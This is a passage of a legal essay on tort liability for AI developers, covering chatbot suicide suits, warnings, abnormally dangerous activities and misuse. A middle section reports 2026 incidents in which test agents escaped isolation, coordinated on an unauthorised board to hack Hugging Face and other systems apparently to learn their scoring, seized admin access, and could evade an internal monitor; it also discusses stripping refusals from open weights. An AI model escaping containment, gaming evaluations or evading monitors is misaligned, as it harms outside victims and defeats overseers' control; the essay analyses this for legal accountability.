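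Sharkey disagrees. In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, she argues that a product claim can rely on all sorts of choices developers make, from cleaning the training data to testing the model. In the example above, the family's expert could offer a retrained model as the alternative design, saying that another month of tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer could then have retrained the model. Ramakrishnan concedes that such choices could support a claim, but he fears that jurors will give them the wrong weight.

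Sharkey's answer works when better testing would have led to a better model, but it works less well when the model was as good as anyone could make it and the company failed to watch how people used it. In Ramakrishnan's hypothetical example, a developer's staff review suspicious activity by hand and carelessly miss someone misusing the model, and changing the model's design would not have made them more attentive.

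He also imagines a separate program that monitors all of a company's models but never communicates with them. If the program misses an attack, the victims could bring a product claim only if a court considered the program part of the product the company sold. The court's decision might depend on how the engineers had connected the two systems, which has nothing to do with whether the company was careful.

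The Raine case could raise this problem. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline but never intervened. The design is at fault if the software recorded the warning signs and nobody had programmed it to respond, but employees are at fault if it alerted them and they did nothing.

*New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) explains that the widow suing over the Florida State University shooting alleges that ChatGPT had no proper way of passing dangerous conversations to a person. This is also a complaint about design, but adding the feature would do little good unless that person responded.

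Many states let plaintiffs claim both a design defect and negligence, but Ramakrishnan doubts that this fully solves the problem, because the same jury hears all the evidence and courts dislike inconsistent verdicts. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeal court held that a jury couldn't find that General Motors had negligently designed a car whose design wasn't defective. The Raines' complaint gives his worry some support. It labels their two negligence claims "design defect" and "failure to warn", so even those claims focus first on the product. Their lawyers could still tell the jury about rushed tests.

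Ramakrishnan doesn't reject product law altogether. He is open to making developers strictly liable for a few kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a user's plainly psychotic delusions, which has little value for the law to protect.

### When a warning is enough

The Raines also asked for a court order requiring OpenAI to warn people about psychological dependency, check users' ages, and refuse to answer questions about methods of self-harm (Godoy, 2025, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide*). A warning is easy to justify because it costs almost nothing and takes little away from the chatbot's usefulness, but it is harder to show that it would have prevented the injury.

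Warning the parents may help when the user is a child. Rinkerman notes that the maker of a children's product may have to give parents enough information to judge the risk and step in. In *Garcia*, the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers, and Judge Conway held that this was enough for the claim to continue. Her allegation is more believable than an argument that a 14-year-old who thought he was in love with a character would have stopped using the app after reading a warning.

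OpenAI can argue that it warned Adam, since ChatGPT allegedly told him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury might be impressed by that, but it might also wonder why the chatbot continued the conversation afterward, if the Raines' account is accurate. Under the 1998 Restatement, courts should not accept a warning in place of a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted, so a notice on the launderette's washing machine wouldn't have excused leaving out the $2 switch. The Second Restatement was more favorable to manufacturers, who could assume that people would read and obey a warning.

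Warnings work best when the user can easily act on them. A chatbot that gives the dose of a medicine can tell the user to check the packet, and most people can do that. A warning that the chatbot may confirm false beliefs is much less useful to someone who already holds a false belief, because he thinks the belief is true.

### Updates after the sale

Under California's jury instruction, jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible "at the time of manufacture". GPT-4o has no single date of manufacture, because OpenAI released it in May 2024 and, according to the Raines, changed its instructions nine months later while Adam was using it. A court could treat each update as a new product. That seems the most sensible approach when the plaintiff blames the update, and it would prevent a developer from defending a February change with tests run the previous spring.

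It is less clear what should happen when a developer learns of a danger and changes nothing. Under the 1998 Restatement, a company may have to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale, if a reasonable company would. But it usually has no duty to recall or improve the product unless a government agency orders a recall or the company starts one itself and handles it carelessly. The rule exists partly because tracing and repairing thousands of old machines is expensive. That reason hardly applies to a chatbot on the developer's own servers. American judges could reach much the same result as European law by treating the continued supply of an uncorrected model as a new sale each day.

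Improvements can also become evidence. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, acknowledging that they could become less reliable in long conversations. By early 2026, it was describing new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. The Raines would presumably want to show a jury that such improvements and tests were possible.

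American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove negligence, because they don't want to discourage repairs. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the Supreme Court of California refused to apply that rule to strict product liability. After an accident, the manufacturer had switched from aluminium to iron, which is stronger, for a gearbox, and the court let the jury hear about the change. The judges thought a company selling thousands of vehicles was unlikely to risk many more lawsuits by leaving a dangerous part in place just to keep evidence of a repair from one jury.

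So in California, the Raines may be able to use OpenAI's later safeguards to support their strict liability claims, but not to prove negligence. They would still face the objection that a test OpenAI developed in 2026 may not have been feasible in 2024. The old refusal rule is better evidence on this point because OpenAI wrote it before GPT-4o existed.

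## Whether AI meets the legal test for abnormal danger

A plaintiff who can't prove a defect may still win if a judge decides that the developer's activity was abnormally dangerous. Under Section 20 of the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even with reasonable care, and if it isn't in common usage. The judge has to decide how to describe the activity before applying either condition, and "AI" is too broad, even broader than the descriptions that most courts in Boston's survey used.

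### Choosing the activity

A frontier developer trains a model, tests it as an agent and releases it, and members of the public then use it. The result under section 20 depends on which of these activities injured the plaintiff.

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, according to Ramakrishnan, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. But adjusting a model's weights inside a data centre is unlikely to injure a stranger, and most of the danger comes later, when the model starts to act. The exception is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it to score higher. If the model attempts those tasks with real tools and a route to the internet, training it is about as risky as testing it.

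Testing a model as an agent fits section 20 better. The testers give it tools and a task, such as breaking into a computer they have prepared, to find out how much damage it could do. They may also remove the safeguards that the public version will have, to see everything the model can do. Only AI companies, government institutes and a few specialist firms do this with the most capable models. If an agent gets out, it can harm people who had nothing to do with the test.

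Release is harder to classify. Section 20 covers only the risk that remains when everyone, including the users, is careful. Harm that requires a criminal user therefore doesn't count, but physical harm from an agent that misbehaves despite a careful user does. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell or distribute dangerous things rather than use them. A developer that runs agents on its own servers is arguably more than a distributor, because its computers carry out whatever the agents do. A developer that publishes the weights looks much more like a distributor. Exempting it from strict liability on that basis would be odd, since it can't withdraw published weights, and people may discover what the model can do only after they have downloaded it.

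Asking a chatbot a question meets neither condition. More than a billion people use AI, and very few of their conversations put anyone in physical danger.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable, unreleased model. According to the company's account, reported by City & State Pennsylvania (2026), it ran the tests in an isolated environment. The models still got onto the internet and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

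METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

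The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed on 16 November 2026. OpenAI says it did not know its agents were responsible until Hugging Face told it days later. At the end of July, Porcaro described the stolen data as "fairly benign" because it consisted of answers to a hacking benchmark.

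Later disclosures were more worrying. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into or attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites, and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. A swarm of them gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

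*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model put malicious software into a public repository from which programmers download code. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

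Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four nonprofits against five AI companies, lists incidents involving some of the other known targets: an attempt on the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and access to Georgia's paywalled vote counts. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that Meta and the UK AI Security Institute also announced serious containment failures that summer.

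### Danger despite care, or a lack of care

The comparison with explosives depends on accidents that happen even when people are careful, and most of these don't seem to be that kind. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The state also alleges that OpenAI had not put in place the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for (as summarised in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026).

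*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) provides some independent evidence. A researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, and found several ways an agent could avoid it. When the testing began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning. By October OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models, so this precaution was evidently feasible, although the company may not have realised before July how badly it was needed.

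Anthropic's mistake was simpler. Checking whether a test computer can reach the internet is as basic a precaution as checking that the road is clear before blasting.

Porcaro calls the OpenAI case a "perfect example" of an activity that stays dangerous whatever anyone does. In the same passage, he says the company tested the model with few safeguards, which makes the case a better example of negligence. A coalition of state attorneys general also sees the problem as irresponsible testing, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

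However, different kinds of testers had similar accidents, which suggests that ordinary care may not be enough. Several organisations lost control of agents within a few months, and one of them, the UK institute, is a government body with no product to rush to market. But they may all have been careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for failing to carry working radios, although most other owners didn't supply them either. He reasoned that an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

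Some invented figures illustrate what a court would need to know. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 agent tests a year. Agents escape in 80 of them if the laboratory has poor isolation and little monitoring, and in four if it takes every precaution worth its cost. If one escape in 1,000 causes a serious physical accident, the laboratory would have such an accident about every 12 years in the first case and about every 250 years in the second.

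If the accident would injure two people, the careful laboratory's risk is too small for section 20. If the accident would disable hospitals across a region and kill 5,000 people, the laboratory still causes an average of 20 deaths a year, and a judge might well call the risk highly significant. Under an official comment to the Second Restatement, even a slight chance can be enough when the possible harm is as great as that of a nuclear explosion.

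Section 20 depends on how often agents would escape from careful testers and how much physical harm would follow. The 2026 incidents show that agents escape when precautions are poor, but they provide little evidence about either question. Even OpenAI's count of more than 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests it ran and how serious each loss of control was. Escapes that happen after the companies improve their isolation and monitoring will be much better evidence.

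A plaintiff might try to avoid this problem by describing the activity more narrowly, as Boston suggested for leaking petrol tanks. California describes the activity as testing dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". Care can't make that activity safe, but only because the description already includes carelessness. "Testing models that can hack, with their safeguards removed" seems a fairer description. A careful developer might have a good reason to do that, and a court could then ask how dangerous it remained despite the developer's care.

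### Common use

Lawyers can argue about whether AI is in common usage, because more than a billion people use it but only a few companies build the most capable models. An official comment to section 20 covers the similar case of electricity and gas, which are in common usage because the wires and pipes reach nearly every home, even if a single company supplies the town. Blasting is not in common usage, because hardly anyone takes part in it, even if many people drive through the finished tunnel.

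Running a public chatbot is difficult to call uncommon because the service, rather like the electricity supply, reaches people at home. Testing hacking agents in a laboratory is more like blasting, because the public may eventually get a safer model but has no connection with the test itself.

Ramakrishnan expects the common-use condition to become a bigger obstacle as dangerous capabilities spread. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that open-source models from China would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. If that happens, running such a model may soon be common, but building one probably won't be. Even if the number of developers grows from a handful to several dozen, there would still be far fewer of them than blasting contractors.

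Shavell thinks the condition is a mistake, and he argues against it in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, the 2018 article in which he also proposed subsidies for useful activities. He agrees that strict liability should depend on danger, but sees no reason to exempt a dangerous activity because many people engage in it. Hunting, construction and the piping of natural gas are all common, and in his view negligence controls their risks inadequately. He also thinks the condition has little basis in earlier law, because the drafters of the first Restatement appear to have invented it. However, English judges had already limited *Rylands* to unusual uses of land, which gave the drafters some precedent.

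Suppose five companies run powerful agents, and each causes $2 million of harm a year despite taking every worthwhile precaution. Strict liability makes them pay the total of $10 million. The agents then become popular, and 5,000 companies run them with the same care, each causing the same amount of harm. The total harm is now $10 billion a year, but the companies no longer have to pay because the activity has become common. Each has as much reason as before to run too many agents, but the law no longer corrects this.

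One reply is that if the 5,000 companies mostly damage one another, as motorists do, they would pay much of the compensation to each other and lose part of it to legal fees. This reply is much weaker if the victims are hospital patients who run no agents. Courts may also understand a common activity well enough to judge it by the ordinary standard of care, but an activity can become common long before anyone understands it, as chatbots did.

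Judges who follow the Third Restatement couldn't adopt Shavell's view, but judges who still use the Second Restatement's six factors could give common use little weight, and a legislature could abolish the requirement that the activity be uncommon.

### Injuries, damage and data

Section 20 covers only activities that threaten physical harm, and it makes defendants liable only for that kind of harm. The Restatement defines physical harm as bodily injury or damage to land, buildings and other tangible property. Nobody has reported such harm from the 2026 incidents, which mostly affected data and computer systems.

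This limit is partly historical, because the doctrine grew out of floods, sparks and flying rock. It also has a practical basis, since an explosion can damage only what it reaches, while a financial loss can pass from one person to another almost without end. If an agent shuts down a payment network for a day, shops lose sales, their suppliers lose orders and the suppliers' drivers lose a day's wages. American courts already refuse most claims like these when the defendant was careless, as they did with the lender's negligence claim in *Ultramares*. They would have even more reason to refuse them when the defendant had done nothing wrong.

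Hugging Face therefore probably couldn't recover under section 20 for the theft of its data or the cost of investigating the theft, and neither could a patient whose health records an agent had copied. Destroyed data is a closer case, because American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether erasing data damages tangible property.

Porcaro thinks courts might be more willing to stretch the doctrine when a cyberattack has physical effects. If an agent disables a hospital's computers and a patient dies because a ventilator stops, that death is the kind of harm section 20 covers. The patient's family would still have to show that the testing had created a highly significant risk of such harm beforehand. The death alone wouldn't prove this, just as one fatal accident doesn't prove that buses are abnormally dangerous.

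The harm must also come from the danger that made the activity abnormal. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. The Supreme Court of Washington refused to apply strict liability, because people consider blasting dangerous because of flying debris and shock waves, not because it might frighten animals. If a judge found the testing of AI agents abnormally dangerous because they might disable hospitals, someone hurt by police following up an agent's false tip could well lose a strict liability claim for the same reason.

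So section 20 would help most with a physical catastrophe, which has not happened yet, and would do very little about the losses that AI agents have caused so far. Legislators who want AI companies to pay for stolen data without proof of fault would have to pass a statute that requires it.

### Drawing a line around dangerous capabilities

Some supporters of strict liability might accept a narrower rule, under which a developer would be strictly liable only for harm from "abnormally dangerous capabilities". Ramakrishnan agrees that this version avoids some absurd results. For example, a model that sends emails very efficiently will help some criminals, but that ability is not in the same class as designing a pathogen.

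He finds the line hard to draw for hacking. At one extreme is a model that can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself, which could kill thousands of people. A second model can only find weaknesses in sophisticated software, and a third can find them only in simple software. All three rely on the ability to find weaknesses, and even an engineer who only wants to repair a flaw often has to show that it could let someone in.

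Ramakrishnan argues that no deep distinction separates these abilities. They differ in how much risk they create, and so in how much caution and justification a release requires. A judge who tried to sort them would make the same judgments as in a negligence case, but less openly.

His objection is convincing for judges, who would have to draw the line after an accident and explain why it fell where it did. It matters less for a legislature, which can pick a somewhat arbitrary line and announce it in advance. A statute could cover any model that passes a specified test, for example by breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. Some models would unluckily land just above the line, and developers might aim just below it, as people do with speed limits and tax thresholds. The test would also need frequent revision, because a network that counts as well defended this year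 may not next year.

Liability would probably be easier to define by what an agent did than by what it can do. A law could make the developer strictly liable whenever its agent broke into a computer without the owner's permission and without a person directing it to. A court can usually decide whether the owner gave permission, and the developer would owe nothing for the many flaws the same model helped engineers repair. Such a law would resemble the Rhode Island bill more than section 20, and it would let Hugging Face recover damages if the statute covered data. It would not address people who deliberately used the model to attack someone.

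### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued over the Hugging Face attack under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers harm or danger to a whole community rather than to a particular victim. The suit might have tested whether a court would treat agents as abnormally dangerous, like dynamite, if the state had made that claim.

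The state's case under both largely concerns what OpenAI knew, said and failed to do. It alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that it misled the public by promising secure test environments and close supervision while breaking its own internal policies. A judge could accept all of this without deciding whether a careful company could have tested the same models safely.

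Public nuisance could also have brought in the explosives comparison, because under the Second Restatement, liability for an unintended nuisance can rest on an abnormally dangerous activity, as well as on carelessness or recklessness. The complaint emphasises carelessness. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which would help with one part of section 20, but says this is because the test environment was flawed and wasn't properly supervised. OpenAI could quote those passages against anyone who later argued that no precaution would have helped.

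Suing in this way makes sense for a state. Headwaters Wire reports that California wants the court to order OpenAI to remove the danger, give up money it gained and pay penalties of $2,500 for each violation. California doesn't need to show that the attack physically injured anyone, a requirement that would be a serious obstacle under section 20. The penalties wouldn't compensate Hugging Face, though.

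Other plaintiffs have avoided the doctrine too. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the same attack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's suit relies on California's computer-crime statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses another's system or causes such access. The nonprofit also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

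That law removes an excuse but doesn't impose strict liability, because the plaintiff still has to prove everything else. Here that includes knowledge, which may be difficult to prove if OpenAI really didn't find out about the attack until Hugging Face told it. The nonprofit will presumably point to the earlier warning signs.

Florida's broader suit against OpenAI has ten counts, none of them for an abnormally dangerous activity. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, four of them allege unfair or deceptive business conduct, two are negligence claims and two are product liability claims, while the last two allege misrepresentation and public nuisance. Lawyers with evidence of broken promises and missing safeguards have little reason to try a novel argument that would make that evidence irrelevant. A court is more likely to have to apply section 20 to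 AI when someone is physically injured and the developer appears to have been careful.

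## Who answers for misuse

Strict liability for blasting falls on the blaster, and usually not on the company that sold the dynamite. People who compare AI with explosives seldom mention this, even though a developer whose model helps a criminal seems at least as similar to the seller as to the blaster.

### The gun maker

In July 1982 a prisoner escaping from an Oregon jail shot Irving Burkett in the head with a .22-calibre pistol small enough to wear as an ornament on a belt buckle. The injury disabled Burkett permanently, and he sued two gun manufacturers. A federal judge dismissed his negligence and product-defect claims. Burkett then argued that designing and selling such pistols was abnormally dangerous, because no amount of care by the maker would remove the risk.

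In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court rejected the argument that making and selling guns should carry strict liability. The court had previously imposed strict liability for blasting, burning fields and spraying weedkiller from the air, which are dangerous while the defendant is doing them, whereas making and selling a gun becomes dangerous only when somebody uses it. The judges thought that making a company pay merely because people could do harm with a sound product would in effect make it liable for every loss its business led to.

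The Third Restatement takes the same view. An official comment to section 20, which Ramakrishnan quotes, attributes the danger of guns to "their improper use", not their sale. Even negligence law often protects sellers. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have driving licences.

A company that sells thousands of tiny pistols can be fairly sure that criminals will use some of them, but a court that attributes all the danger to the user never has to consider whether the benefits of those sales outweighed the harm. However, a rule that held sellers liable for every predictable crime would also cover kitchen knives and cars.

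Courts can be stricter with a defendant who still has the dangerous item. In *Yukon Equipment*, the owner of the explosives was liable even though thieves had set them off. A developer that runs a model on its own servers also still has the model, so it is harder for the developer to argue, as a gun maker can, that the product had left its control.

Congress has given gun makers more protection than the courts did. It passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005, after dozens of cities and counties sued the industry. The Act bars most civil suits, including negligence suits, against makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. It has exceptions, including for a seller who supplies a gun to someone likely to misuse it and for a company that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary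 School sued under the marketing exception, and the rifle maker's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. In 2025 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the Act barred Mexico's suit over guns that reached its drug cartels.

AI companies could ask Congress for a similar shield, but the gun cases would give them little support because Congress was making a political choice. It justified that choice partly by the constitutional right to own guns, and there is no comparable right to own an AI agent that can hack into hospitals.

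### The valve and the gasket

Lawyers for a developer may prefer to compare its model with a non-defective part that another company built into a dangerous machine. The leading California case is *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), decided by the state's Supreme Court. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of an aircraft carrier from 1965 to 1967, breathed in asbestos dust, and died of cancer about forty years later. His family sued the makers of the ship's pumps and valves, who had delivered the equipment at least twenty years before he came aboard. The Navy had since replaced the original asbestos gaskets, and both the replacements and the insulation around the equipment came from other firms.

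The family argued that the makers could have foreseen this. The court held that foreseeability wasn't enough for either strict liability or negligence. A manufacturer is liable for harm from someone else's product only if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or if it took a substantial part in creating the dangerous combination. Washington's highest court and a federal appeals court had already reached similar conclusions, according to Mondaq (2012).

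*DeVries*, the turbine case that Sharkey relies on, seems to conflict with *O'Neil* but didn't overrule it, because *DeVries* applies only to maritime claims. The facts also differ, since the turbines needed the asbestos parts and the California judges saw no evidence that the pumps and valves in *O'Neil* did.

### The stolen poison

Robert Stevens died in Florida in 2001 after inhaling anthrax that someone had mailed to his workplace. His widow, Maureen, alleged that the anthrax came from an Army laboratory in Maryland or from Battelle, a private research institute, and that the Army had been missing samples since 1992. The government and Battelle replied that they had no duty to protect a stranger from a criminal they couldn't control.

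In the Supreme Court of Florida's *United States of America v. Stevens* (2008), four of the five judges held that a laboratory working with material such as anthrax owes the general public reasonable care to keep it out of the wrong hands. The greater the danger someone creates, the more care they have to take, and people could do almost nothing to protect themselves once the anthrax was loose.

This duty arose under negligence law. Mrs Stevens had conceded that she couldn't bring a strict liability claim against the federal government. The dissenting judge thought strict liability should have applied anyway, but only to protect people the laboratory should have recognised as likely to come to harm. His stricter rule would have protected fewer people, because he rejected a duty to the whole public.

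The Florida court assumed the widow's allegations were true, and the following year a federal appeals court returned the case, *Stevens v. Battelle Memorial Institute*, to the trial judge. The government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million without admitting fault, so no court decided whether the Army had been careless.

*Stevens* fits a developer that lets thieves copy a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan would apply the same reasoning to a developer that lends a model to outside testers without vetting them properly, if a criminal on the testers' staff then steals it. The reasoning would also cover weights that go missing on the way to a government laboratory. OpenAI guarded against this risk at least once by delivering a model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort. The comparison is much weaker for models that can't do anything very dangerous, because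 the Florida judges relied on anthrax's extraordinary danger.

### Four kinds of misuse

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns how to break into databases and then empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. He uses it to show that a general rule of strict liability for misuse would go too far, and he expects that virtually any court would reject it. The developer here is like the car dealer, because nearly everyone who takes the lessons will use them honestly, and the thief may have typed nothing that revealed his plan. If he had asked for help with that particular wallet and said it wasn't his, the developer would be more like a gun shop whose customer has just threatened his neighbour.

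Suppose a user tells an agent to break into a hospital's network. The agent, running on the developer's servers, finds a weakness in the network, writes the attack and carries it out over six hours. The developer could have cut off the agent at any time during those six hours, whereas a gun maker isn't present when someone fires the gun. This weakens any argument by the developer that the user's instruction was like pulling a trigger. *Stevens* is a better comparison, because it concerned a dangerous thing that the defendant still controlled and could guard against criminals. It supports a duty to monitor the agent, but not a duty to pay when reasonable monitoring fails.

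The developer would probably have trouble arguing that the crime was unforeseeable, since AI companies have warned publicly about attacks of this kind. Courts now tend to let a criminal's act excuse a defendant only if the defendant couldn't have foreseen it, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). The paper adds that foreseeability is flexible, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair. State courts have differed over gun makers' liability for mass shootings, and they may well differ over AI developers' liability for misuse.

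A jury would also want to know who the developer had given access to. OpenAI asks people who want its models for high-risk security work to verify their identity, and Anthropic gave one powerful model to selected organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. These checks are a little like those on gun buyers. As they become normal, a developer will find it harder to argue that it was reasonable to give its strongest hacking agent to anyone with an email address.

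The third example is a hospital that retrains a reliable model on its own records, nearly all of which concern adults. The model then recommends adult doses for children. *O'Neil* fits this example fairly well, and the hospital should answer for the injuries. The developer would share the blame if its engineers had helped choose the records, or if the model had been producing false doses before the retraining.

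The comparison is imperfect because replacing a gasket leaves the rest of the valve unchanged, while retraining a model can weaken safeguards that the hospital never meant to alter. If the developer knows this and sells retraining as a service without warning the hospital, its own product has arguably contributed to the harm.

In the last example, a developer publishes the weights of a model that it has trained to refuse to help with cyberattacks. Someone removes the refusals with further training and uses the model to attack a power company. None of the three comparisons helps much. The anthrax laboratory never offered samples to the public. The pumps and valves didn't give off asbestos dust by themselves, whereas this model could plan an attack before anyone altered it.

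Cases about machine guards are a closer comparison. New York's highest court held in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980) that the maker of a plastic-moulding machine wasn't liable for its design after a factory cut a hole in the safety gate. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a shop had taken the guard off a meat grinder, and the same court held that the maker might still have to warn people about using the grinder without it. A warning can protect a shop assistant who doesn't realise that a guard is missing, but it doesn't protect the power company, because the person who removed the model's safeguards wanted it to be dangerous.

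*Robinson* would help the developer if a court treated the model's refusals as a guard that somebody else had destroyed. But the developer would have to show more than that the model was safe when it was published.

 

A safeguard that people can easily remove protects the public only from those who don't bother to remove it. If the developer knew when it published the weights that the model's refusals were easy to remove, a court should judge the release as though the model had none. Whether the developer is liable would then depend on how much the model added to what criminals could already download, and on how useful it was to researchers and to engineers defending computers.

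### Too many uses to insure

The courier's steering model can do harm in only a few ways, such as when somebody overloads a cart, sends it onto a motorway or uses it to carry a bomb. An engineer could quickly list most of them. Nobody could do the same for a foundation model, which might help with fraud, stalking, forgery, poisoning or thousands of other wrongs. Ramakrishnan argues that this makes misuse much harder for its developer to anticipate, and therefore harder to insure against. He quotes *O'Neil*, in which the judges doubted that manufacturers could insure against the "unknowable risks and hazards" of every product that people might use with theirs.

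An insurer can set a premium for each cart and adjust it as accidents happen. But suppose a general model might help someone commit a crime that does $500 million of harm. One expert puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in 50, so the expected loss is either $500,000 or $10 million a year. If the insurer uses the lower estimate, it could lose heavily, and if it uses the higher one, it may charge twenty times too much, so it might reasonably refuse to cover the risk.

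That is a good reason not to make developers pay for every misuse, but someone still has to bear the losses. If the developer can't insure against a $500 million crime, the victims probably can't either, and they know less about the model. The difficulty is also smaller for the worst misuses. In 2023 leading companies promised the White House that they would test their models for misuse, including help with designing or acquiring weapons. A law limited to a short list of such dangers would give insurers a more definite risk to price.

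### Tracing the attack

A developer's logs can tie an attack to a model the developer hosts, but seldom to one that a criminal has downloaded. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved.

Invented figures show how this could distort a developer's choice. Suppose a hosted model would do $40 million of expected harm, and victims could trace 80 per cent of it to the developer. Publishing the weights would raise the expected harm to $60 million, but victims could trace only 10 per cent. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $32 million if it hosted the model and $6 million if it published the weights. Publishing would therefore save it $26 million in damages, even though it would add $20 million to the expected harm.

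Under negligence, a developer that hosts the model carefully owes nothing. If a court would call publication careless, a developer that publishes it expects to pay $6 million. Negligence therefore discourages the riskier choice, as Ramakrishnan argues, but not by much, because a developer that expected publication to bring in $10 million of extra business would still publish.

Courts have occasionally helped victims who couldn't identify the company that harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had developed a tumour after her mother took DES, a drug for pregnant women that many firms made to the same formula. She couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken, but the Supreme Court of California allowed her to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. This would be hard to apply to AI, because models differ in what they can do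 and victims may not know that an attacker used one. It might work if an attack clearly required an ability that only two or three published models had.

Even a victim who identifies the model has to show that it made a difference. The developer can answer that the criminal would otherwise have used a competitor's model, and this answer becomes more persuasive with every capable model published.

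Logs can also hurt the company that keeps them, since a victim's lawyers may use them to prove what it knew. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep fewer logs, even when it hosts its models. Legislators could require developers to keep logs for a few years, or let courts presume that the model was connected to the harm when a developer has deleted them. Either rule would conflict somewhat with users' privacy, which New Jersey's chatbot bill tries to protect by limiting how long providers may keep conversations.

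### Dividing the bill

Several companies may have contributed to one injury, so the law also has to divide the cost among them. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, compare a business that uses an AI agent to an employer, who can be liable for carelessly choosing or supervising a worker. The hospital in the third example would have chosen carelessly if it never tested the model on children's cases, and supervised carelessly if no pharmacist checked the doses. If an agent hands part of its work to other agents and chooses them badly, Gabison and Xian would usually say the business failed to supervise it.

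Gabison and Xian recognise a case for making the provider pay, since users often can't detect or repair a defect in an agent. But providers can't predict how customers will use their agents and may not want an open-ended risk. Gabison and Xian therefore suggest that providers and users divide the risk by contract, after legislators or courts have made clear who is liable by default.

A contract that assigns liability could work well between a developer and a large hospital, which can bargain over the price and buy insurance. A small clinic will probably have to accept whatever terms the developer offers. An injured child hasn't signed the contract, so it should decide only which company finally bears the cost, not whether the child is compensated.

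The criminal is always liable in principle, but the laws and bills described earlier divide responsibility among others in different ways. They would treat two of the examples roughly as follows.

| | A user directs a hosted agent's attack | A hospital retrains a sound model badly |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island bill | Not the developer, because the user intended the attack | Not the developer, if the hospital could reasonably have foreseen the harm |
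| AI LEAD Act | The developer, if the misuse was foreseeable and the design defective | The hospital, if it substantially modified the model |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | The developer, if weak safeguards made the model defective and the law covers the loss | The hospital, if the change was substantial and outside the developer's control |

Porcaro's proposal is harsher on developers in the first example, because the company hosting the agent would be strictly liable together with the user. This matters a lot in practice because the user may be in prison, abroad or penniless.

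Suppose a patient loses $10 million because of an attack, and a jury assigns 70 per cent of the responsibility to the criminal, 20 per cent to a careless developer and 10 per cent to the careless company that deployed the agent. If each pays only its own share and the criminal has nothing, the patient gets $3 million. If the companies are jointly and severally liable, she can collect the full $10 million from either.

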